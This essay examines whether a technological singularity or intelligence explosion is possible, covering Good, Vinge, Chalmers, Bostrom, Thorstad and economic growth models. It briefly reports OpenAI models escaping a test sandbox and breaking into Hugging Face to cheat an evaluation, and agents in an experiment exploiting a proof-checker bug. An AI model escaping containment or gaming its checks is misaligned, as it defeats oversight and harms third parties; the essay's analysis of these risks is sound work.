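# Whether a technological singularity can be reached, and what it would mean for firms and countries that had not invested in AI

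## What singularity and self-improvement mean

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technical change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast for existing expectations to hold. In the usual account, this would happen through feedback, with AI systems helping to make better AI systems, which then help more. For decades the idea was discussed mostly by speculative mathematicians and in science fiction, but in 2026 it entered ordinary business talk. Elon Musk said in January that the world had entered the singularity, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said much the same in July. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Welcome to the singularity* that in August the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors they had been running the firm on that assumption since New Year's Day.

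If they are right, a firm or country that has put no money or effort into AI may have a problem. The size of that problem depends on what "singularity" means. Under some definitions it is little more than a fast-moving software market, while under others an unprepared firm would have no time to react.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The first person known to have discussed one in technology is the mathematician John von Neumann. In the memorial essay *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Ulam summarised the conversation in his own words in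 a single sentence, which does not mention intelligent machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

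In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "singularity" for the change that greater-than-human intelligence would cause. Vinge described it as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and expected it by 2030. The intelligence could come from computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge thought that von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, and that without superhuman intelligence the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. The essay also describes a future without a singularity, in which engineers cannot automate the growing complexity of design work, hardware performance levels off, and very powerful computers never "wake up".

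Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a mass readership and changed it again. Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in computing and other technologies to a singularity in 2045, by which time people would be merging with their machines. Vinge's main point was that forecasts stop working at the singularity, yet Kurzweil forecasts in some detail what comes after it. Kurzweil also granted that nothing in this picture is infinite and that it only looks that way from a limited vantage point.

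### How developers make and measure AI models

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by adjusting them using large amounts of data. After training, the weights stay fixed. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, stress that a model learns nothing lasting from the tasks it performs. To get a smarter model, a developer needs another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and a great deal of energy. Compute is the computing power used to train models, test ideas for better ones and run the finished product.

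Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a new training method produces a model as good as last year's best with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. It matters to the argument about feedback because better ideas can raise it without new data centres, so an AI system that is good at research could improve it directly.

Capability is harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score for each model, so that readers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Unlike length or money, such a score has no natural unit, so whether its rise looks steady or explosive depends partly on how its makers chose the scale.

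The difference between open-weight and closed AI models matters to anyone who starts late. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run, while a closed model is available only by buying access from the company that keeps its files.

### Four claims under one word

People who say that the singularity is coming, or has come, may be making any of four claims. In rising order of strength:

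1. AI helps to build AI.
2. AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. This is self-sustaining acceleration.
3. AI capability rises very rapidly, with each gain feeding the next. This is an intelligence explosion.
4. Growth follows a curve that passes every finite level by a certain date. This is a vertical asymptote.

AI already helps to build AI. According to Fortune (2026), the AI company Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to make better ones, which then contribute more to making the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term more narrowly, for a system that designs and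 develops its successor fully autonomously, and says of that, "We are not there yet".

Help of this kind can continue for decades without progress becoming self-sustaining. Engineers have long used computers to design new computer chips, and chips improved rapidly, but the industry also kept spending more. Kurzweil attributed part of the acceleration to those growing budgets. The same difficulty arises in judging AI companies today. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced a chart from an OpenAI report in which the median researcher's daily AI spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. If OpenAI's research sped up over those months, better AI and the greater amount of computing each researcher used may both have contributed. Showing that the acceleration was self-sustaining would require separating the two effects.

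Self-sustaining acceleration can be gradual. Suppose a laboratory with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips improves its models by 10% in the first year, 10.5% in the second, 11% in the third, and so on. After ten years the models would be about 3.2 times as good as at the start, compared with 2.6 times at a constant 10%. A firm could adapt to that without much trouble. Whether acceleration becomes an explosion depends on how strong the feedback is and how long each round takes.

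An explosion can also happen without a vertical asymptote. If capability, on some agreed measure, doubled every month, it would grow about a millionfold in twenty months. That growth would be explosive, but capability would still be finite on every date. Vinge described the event as "an exponential runaway", and an exponential curve has no vertical asymptote.

A singularity requires the growth rate to rise fast enough as the quantity grows. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate of change is proportional to the size, dN/dt = aN, so every doubling takes the same time. If the rate of change is instead proportional to the square of the size, dN/dt = aN², the solution is N = 1/(a(T − t)), which goes to infinity as the time t approaches the date T. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 16 years, the next takes 8, then 4, then 2, and infinitely many doublings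 fit inside 32 years.

The best-known curve of this type comes from *Doomsday*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted two millennia of human population growth and found that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact day was largely a joke, but the mechanism behind such a curve was more serious, since more people produce more inventions, and more inventions support more people. Population growth slowed from the 1960s, as Alexander (2019) relates in *1960*, and the date passed last month with somewhat over eight billion people alive. A vertical asymptote is first of all a property of an equation, and it gives a date by which the model must have stopped describing the world. Alexander adds that the episode is still relevant because AI might turn money into researchers, and so restart the loop that slowing population growth had broken.

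### Whether the singularity has begun

Altman said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the models were trying to cheat on an internal evaluation.

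Altman's essay from the year before, *The Gentle Singularity*, makes clearer what he means by the word. It calls the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguishes this from a system that autonomously updates its own code. It says the singularity "happens bit by bit", along one smooth curve, and that living through it will probably feel impressive but manageable. In this sense the July statement is not far-fetched, since AI does help to build AI and capabilities are rising quickly. Much of the audience took the statement to mean something stronger. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) presented it as a claim that the technology can now improve itself, with rapid progress that may be hard to control.

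Riemer and Peter, of the University of Sydney, answered the stronger claim. Their definition, taken from Vinge, requires that the system repeatedly improve itself and that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence. They find that neither condition has been met. A model cannot change its weights while it runs, and people start every training run. They grant that AI models generate training data, tune prompts and write code for the software around them, but only within a process that humans start. The two sides barely disagree about the facts. Altman counts AI's help with research as the early form of self-improvement, whereas Riemer and Peter would not count it while humans are still involved.

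The fixed weights support this argument less than they seem to. Good's machine designs a better machine, but it does not need to edit itself while running. A series of models with fixed weights would fit Good's description if each did most of the work on the next. The human role in starting and supplying each round is a better objection, because it bears on whether the loop could run without added inputs.

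Riemer and Peter also argue that "surpass" makes no sense here, because the abilities of people and machines don't fall on a single scale. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Their objection is fair against loose talk of machines catching up, but not against Good's definition, which requires superiority in every intellectual activity and so needs no common scale. In October 2026, by Kahn's account, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 outstanding problems. The papers showed an extraordinary command of mathematics, but a machine that excels in only one field does not meet Good's definition.

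In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term, then tried several definitions himself. He found that people can still shut the systems off, that nobody has merged with a computer, and that the future has not become wholly unpredictable. Each is a reasonable test of some version of the idea, but none addresses the modest claim that AI is helping to build AI.

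The answer can change considerably with the term used, as two statements by Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, show. In Anthropic's June text, Clark and his coauthor denied that full recursive self-improvement had arrived. In October, he told an audience at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that "The singularity is here", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026). The statements are compatible because the second was about AI contributing to scientific discovery, which improves technology, which allows better AI. Clark still expected the general acceleration of science to happen in the coming years, so by "here" he seems to mean that this process has begun but most of its effect is yet to come.

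Stripe uses "singularity" in another, purely economic sense. According to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*, Stripe conceded in its letter that the term is vague and perhaps overused, and pointed to a break in long-term trends, above all a sharp rise in the number of new firms created. This may well be the most useful sense of the word for a business, but Vinge would not have accepted it, since a boom in new companies doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

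Quiroz-Gutierrez identifies a problem with defining the singularity as a gradual change. If the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, every new capability can be taken as another sign that it has arrived. A claim that is so easy to confirm is of very little use to a firm making plans.

### Three ways of not having invested

"Not having invested in AI" is almost as vague. It can mean that a firm or country has not built AI, meaning it has trained no models of its own and owns no large stock of chips. It can mean that it does not use AI, so its staff work much as they did in 2020. Or it can mean that it has bought AI tools but not reorganised work around them, so documents still go through the same departments and approvals.

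Nearly every firm has not invested in AI in the sense of building its own model, but for most this is no more of a handicap than not owning a power station, because they can rent a closed model or download an open-weight one. Kahn's article reports that one-person firms in the United States have increased by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. The Nasdaq Economic Institute, which analysed the census data, attributes the difference to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The article also reports that the median business among Stripe's new customers in 2026 was earning 50% more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. Better tools may not be the only cause of either change, but founders like these do not have to train a model or rebuild an old organisation.

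An established firm that has not invested in AI may lack software less than it lacks complementary investment, meaning the reorganised work, data, skills and equipment without which a bought technology yields little. What a firm loses by waiting therefore depends mainly on whether it uses AI and reorganises its work around it. The firms at risk are those that have made no serious effort at either by the time AI can do most of their mental work. Building AI matters more for countries, because a government may care a good deal about who owns the chips and who can cut off access to the models.

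## The argument that machines would design better machines

Whether AI could leave an unprepared firm no time to react depends on whether an intelligence explosion is possible. I. J. Good gave the standard argument that one is possible, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later tried to make it more exact. All three versions depend on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next.

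### Good's missing step

Good (1962) gave an early form of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main difficulty would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Matching a human baby would cost many times as much, but matching or surpassing the baby Newton would then cost only a small percentage more. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely.

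The famous version of 1965 is only a few lines long. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine can design a better one in turn, and the gains do not fade.
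5. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but left step 4 unstated. The reasoning works up to that point. If people designed the machine, and it is better than people at design, then it can design something better than itself. But this doesn't establish how much better. If the first successor is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, every machine improves on the one before, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however long the series continues.

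### Chalmers: from AI to AI++

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) split the argument into three premises. He defined AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI before long (within centuries), that AI will lead to AI+ soon after (within decades), and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that (also within decades). Each premise is conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war or a ban.

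Chalmers argued that AI is achievable because the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

Going from AI to AI+ requires an extendible method, meaning a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because although it produces human-level intelligence every day, doing it better does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more faithful emulation is only a closer copy of the same brain. Machine learning looks more promising, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

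One reason to doubt that machines would design better machines is the "abstraction barrier" discussed in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress beyond human level. Models that learn mainly from human writing may be able to recombine human concepts but not form new ones. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but all of it from before Newton, seems very unlikely to have arrived at general relativity. The best reply is that better AI may not require such original ideas. According to the report, most gains in algorithmic efficiency over the past decade came from many small changes that add up, and a system limited to recombining known ideas could plausibly find more of those.

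Chalmers made Good's missing step explicit in his argument for the jump to AI++. His proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of AI, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers thought it was perhaps the most promising place for an opponent to attack, and he gave the series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% increases as an example of how it might fail.

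He also gave a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires some capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, so that better programmers create still better programmers. It also requires that improving this capacity would improve others that people care about, such as the ability to do science. Someone who thinks that intelligence is many separate skills can therefore still consider the argument, but has to ask whether each skill would improve along with the self-amplifying one.

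### Bostrom: effort divided by difficulty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how fast the change would be. His formula is

dI/dt = O/R

where I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and R is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. Once a system does much of the work on itself, O rises with I. What happens next depends on R.

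| Effort (O) | Difficulty (R) | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Linear |
| Proportional to intelligence | Constant | Exponential |
| Proportional to intelligence | Proportional to intelligence | Linear |
| Proportional to intelligence | Falls as 1/intelligence | Vertical asymptote |

Feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works out the case in which the difficulty of further improvement rises with intelligence. The system puts ever more effort into improving itself, but the effort only just keeps up with the difficulty. In Bostrom's most dramatic model, the difficulty falls instead, and intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

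Benthall also argued that one essential skill, prediction, must eventually become very hard to improve. A program's calculations can become more accurate only until they are exact, and its hardware limits its speed. It cannot improve its starting assumptions just by thinking, and it has to get new data from the outside world. This is a good argument against a program becoming superintelligent without new hardware or data. It is weaker against a company that keeps buying chips and collecting data, and it doesn't show that existing systems are anywhere near the limits. Benthall did not consider it decisive.

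### Thorstad's case against the explosion

The most thorough philosophical reply to Chalmers and Bostrom is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad rejects the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow faster and faster, ending in a break in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the predicted growth. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, he points out, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

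This is a demanding version of the hypothesis, and refuting it would not refute the weaker versions. A firm could be in serious trouble long before AI became a thousand times more intelligent than its staff.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. One is that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim that it will happen needs extraordinary evidence. This challenges the conclusion without disputing a particular premise. A defender can answer that Good and Chalmers describe a mechanism, and that anyone who accepts their premises has to accept the result, however strange. But one of those premises, the proportionality thesis, is itself a claim about sustained growth, so I think Thorstad is right that the burden of proof is on the defender.

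Another reason is that good ideas become harder to find, which counts against the proportionality thesis and against Bostrom's idea of falling difficulty. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish go first whether people or machines are fishing. The best reply is that the number of machine researchers could grow very quickly. Keeping chip progress going takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with algorithmic efficiency, grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers in little more than a year. Their estimate includes hardware spending that grows 2.5-fold a year. With constant spending, by their figures, it would take about two years, which is still much faster than training people.

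Thorstad uses bottlenecks to dispute the words "soon after" in Chalmers's premises. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole process runs only ten times faster. This is a strong objection to the idea that machines could take over the world within hours. It offers less reassurance to a firm that makes five-year plans, because at ten times the speed, five years of progress takes six months.

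Physical constraints, such as heat, energy and the cost of chip factories, are reasons to doubt that improvement can repeat indefinitely. Chalmers replies that the argument requires only a limited number of generations, and that it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest intelligence that physics allows. This is a good answer on ultimate limits, but nearer ones, such as the supply of electricity, could still lengthen the time between generations.

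The last of the five reasons challenges the assumption that better hardware produces proportionate gains in intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

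The best reply is that "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic by design. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one, whether the players are amateurs or grandmasters, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had noted that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one. Neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure how much faster or better the next system gets made, which is what matters for the loop.

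Thorstad then disputes the positive arguments for proportionality, including Chalmers's example of Alan Turing. Chalmers suggested that Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing produced a computer while the average person produced nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it cannot show that large gains will continue. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and yet much worse at designing computers.

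Chalmers can avoid the confusion by talking about design ability throughout, as the version of his argument without intelligence allows. Thorstad replies that Turing's machines had no obvious design ability to pass on. That reply is weaker now, because today's models write much of the code at AI companies and so have some design ability. The objection about a single early case still stands. Chalmers's better defence is that even if gains in intelligence shrink, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects as an explosion.

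Thorstad's main objection to Bostrom concerns the history of computing. Bostrom supported his claim that difficulty was falling by supposing that computing capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the effort rose enormously, which suggests that difficulty was rising. Thorstad also finds that Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low difficulty either describe ordinary improvements, such as training on a larger library, or restate the hope that a single clever insight will be enough. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, argued that developers would probably have used up the easy gains on the way to human-level AI. For example, if a machine could learn a great deal by reading the internet, developers would let it do so before it reached human-level intelligence.

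Bostrom's defenders can drop the claim that difficulty falls and still keep exponential growth, provided that difficulty stays constant. The growth would then have no vertical asymptote, and it may be quite slow.

### A brilliant prover with ordinary judgement

Suppose a company builds a system that can prove almost any theorem within reach of existing methods but is no better than the company's researchers at deciding what to work on. This is not very far from reality. Besides OpenAI's batch of mathematical papers, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-made proof about the equations of fluid flow, on a problem mathematicians had already identified as important.

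A system this narrow does not meet Good's definition, so his argument does not apply to it. Nor does it count as AI+ in Chalmers's sense. Chalmers's version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence fits better, with theorem proving as the capacity that might amplify itself. It could do so to some extent, because a computer can check formal proofs. The system could therefore generate correct proofs for its successor to learn from, much as the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by learning from its own games. But AlphaZero's success at Go did not make it good at anything else, and getting better at proofs may similarly not improve a system's research judgement.

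In Bostrom's formula, the prover adds effort to only one part of the work. If proofs and derivations take up a fifth of the company's research time, doing them instantly makes the research 25% faster. The next prover, however good, cannot save that time again, so the loop stops after one useful gain.

A system that works cheaply enough needs less judgement about where to start, because it can try a thousand questions and keep the interesting answers. That may be good enough in mathematics, but judgement matters much more in AI research, where testing a poor idea can use up a lot of expensive computing.

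Repeated improvement also requires a way to tell whether each new system is better, and people become poor judges once systems outperform them. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and it is a threat to repeated gains that Thorstad's five reasons do not cover. They describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues, who had a group of AI agents prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Genewein and colleagues see AI monitors as a possible remedy but consider the general problem unsolved.

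### Other routes to superintelligence

Even if Good's argument fails, superintelligence could arrive in some other way. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The groups they have in mind are tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, which is a stricter standard than Good's. They describe four routes to it from human-level AI: more compute and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive self-improvement, which is the only one Good's argument covers.

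The most interesting alternative route is through groups of machines, because it doesn't need any individual machine to become a genius. Even if AI stops improving at about the level of a capable person, a company could run millions of copies if compute keeps growing. The copies could divide up the work and share what they learn much faster than people can. It is not yet clear whether such a group would become more intelligent than its members or just get through more work. Today's groups of AI agents often gain more from working in parallel than from specialisation.

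The report also describes self-improvement more broadly than Good, who had in mind AI improving the code and designs of its successors. AI can also produce data, tools and proofs that later systems learn from, and groups of AI systems can divide their labour more efficiently and use the resources they save to grow.

The report describes several further obstacles to these routes. Developers may run out of good training data, chips and energy may come to cost more than AI brings in, or neural networks may be the wrong approach. Each obstacle has a possible remedy; simulations, for example, could supply more training data. Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which obstacles will only slow progress and which will stop it.

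People may also choose to slow AI development, though Genewein and colleagues doubt that a deliberate slowdown would last, because companies and countries compete. Chalmers counted such a choice among his defeaters, and thought a lack of will, in people or machines, was the most likely obstacle to a singularity. In 1962, Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it enlarge itself instead.

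### What logic can settle and what needs measurement

Good's intelligence explosion is not logically certain, because machines could keep improving for ever without getting far. It is not logically impossible either, even if nothing grows for ever, because a few dozen generations of large improvements would be enough. The shape of the growth can be calculated once someone specifies how effort and difficulty change with intelligence.

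Measurement is needed to establish how they actually change, what share of research AI cannot speed up, and whether research judgement improves along with technical skill. The proportionality thesis needs the most evidence because it has to hold over many generations of systems that nobody has built yet.

Early measurements may not show whether improvement will keep compounding. Genewein and colleagues warn that when one process speeds research up while another slows it down, the difference between their rates is hard to detect at the start. In one hypothetical series of AI systems, every generation improves by 10%. In another, the first improvement is also 10%, but each later one is a tenth smaller than the last (9%, then 8.1%, and so on). After three generations the first series is up 33% and the second 30%, a difference well within the uncertainty of most benchmarks. After 49 generations,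 the first has grown more than a hundredfold and the second about 2.6-fold.

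## Whether each improvement makes the next easier or harder

A better AI system adds to the research effort behind the next one, but building it also uses up ideas that were easy to find. Gains compound if the first effect is larger and shrink if the second is. Economists have compared the same two effects in ordinary industries for decades, and most attempts to measure them in AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995.

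### The growth equation and its threshold

Jones's equation describes how fast a technology improves:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, which for AI can be algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The philosopher Toby Ord explains the two exponents in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The first, λ, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. It is at most 1, and if it is 0.5, a company needs four times the staff to double its output of ideas. The second, β, measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. If β is zero, a fixed staff can raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves each time A quadruples.

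So with a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows whenever β is above zero. Steady growth requires ever more researchers, because L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort then brings λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the return to research. Analysts can estimate it from history by dividing the number of times a technology doubled by the number of times the research effort behind it doubled.

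Now suppose that AI does all the research. If a company has a fixed amount of compute, C, and better algorithms let it run more artificial researchers on the same chips, then L = C · A. Doubling A doubles the workforce. Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The new exponent is p = 1 + λ − β. When p = 1, growth is exponential. When p is greater than 1, the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, so the acceleration is self-sustaining. This happens when λ is greater than β, which means the return to research is greater than 1.

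Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model approaches infinity at eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling less than doubles, because the workforce doubles each time.

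Replacing L with C · A overstates what AI can do now, because it assumes that AI can do every part of the research. But it also treats better AI as simply more AI, with no gain in quality. Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the artificial researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

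Ord uses r for the exponent on A, here called p, while Eth and Davidson use r for the return to research. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but confusing them can mislead at other values. If p is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the return to research is 2 and λ is 1, p is only 1.5 and each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before.

### Doubling times on either side of the threshold

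In general, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months:

| Exponent p | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.2 months | 1.5 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 6.9 months | 24 months | 121 months |

With p = 1.2, each doubling takes about 87% as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only about 46 months in total, and the curve goes to infinity at that point. With p = 0.8, the eleventh doubling takes four times as long as the first.

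If λ is 1, these exponents correspond to returns to research of 1.25 and 0.83. A modest error in measuring the return could therefore turn one forecast into the other.

The asymptote at 46 months also depends on the exact form of the equation. If dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, any acceleration leads to a vertical asymptote, but Ord points out that this is not true of other forms. For example, if dA/dt is proportional to A · log A, A eventually grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if each artificial researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers. The asymptote also requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks is highly unlikely.

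### Evidence from chips, crops and software

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who divided research spending by researchers' wages to get a number of "effective researchers" and compared it with progress in each field. According to New Things Under the Sun's *Innovation (mostly) Gets Harder*, chips kept improving by 35% a year while the number of effective researchers grew nearly twentyfold from 1971. Research effort on corn and soybeans rose more than twentyfold on a narrow measure, and sixfold on a broad one that includes work on fertilisers and pesticides, but yields grew no faster than before. Cotton and wheat were partial exceptions, since their yields rose steadily for long periods on roughly constant research.

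An intelligence explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ, so this study does not rule one out, though sceptics often cite it as evidence against one. It found that β was above zero in most of the fields examined, which means that a fixed staff would have made slower and slower progress. Over some four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. That is a return to research of nearly 5, far above the threshold of 1. For corn, whose yields roughly doubled in half a century, the return was below a half. If these products could have done the research themselves, progress in chips might have accelerated explosively, while progress in corn would still have slowed.

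The economist Noah Smith raises a different objection in Noahpinion's *Answering the Techno-Pessimists, Part 4*. He argues that researchers can open new fields when old ones run out of ideas. Before the 1940s, for example, there were no transistors to improve. Smith concedes, however, that Bloom and his coauthors found the same pattern in the economy as a whole, where the number of researchers grew enormously without a matching rise in productivity growth. New fields seem to have kept progress going without reducing the research effort it requires.

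For AI software, Eth and Davidson drew on work by Epoch AI that used the number of researchers in a field to approximate research effort. In image recognition, efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, and the central estimate of the return to research was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for reducing the data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Preliminary work by Epoch suggested that the return for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

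Most of these figures are above 1, which is why Eth and Davidson think a software explosion after full automation is quite possible. But the range for image recognition includes both futures in the table above. Most of the data also concern the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of artificial researchers depends on the compute needed to run one.

A more serious problem is that researchers also had far more computing power for experiments every year. If some of the progress came from that computing power, the return to researchers alone is lower than it looks. Growing compute may also have made new, easy discoveries possible at each scale, and these would stop if the hardware stayed the same. Eth and Davidson allow for this by lowering their best guess to somewhere between 0.5 and 2. The threshold is well inside that range, so the historical evidence on software does not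 settle whether a fully automated loop would accelerate.

### How strong the loop is today

AI does not yet do all the research, so today's loop must be weaker than the one Eth and Davidson describe. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much weaker it is. They split the loop into three links.

The first is the return to research. They put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the compute available for experiments were all roughly tripling every year. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, assuming that better algorithms help as much as a matching increase in training compute. The third is how much each additional point raises research effort.

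These figures give the threshold at which the loop sustains itself. Doubling efficiency raises the index by 4.5 points. With a return of 1, doubling efficiency again takes twice the research effort, so the 4.5-point rise has to double research effort. That requires a gain of about 15% per point. One point is roughly the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the loop would just sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

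To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two models, Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so 9% is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

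The gap between the two percentages is less certain than it looks, because the 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful use to writing much of the code. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

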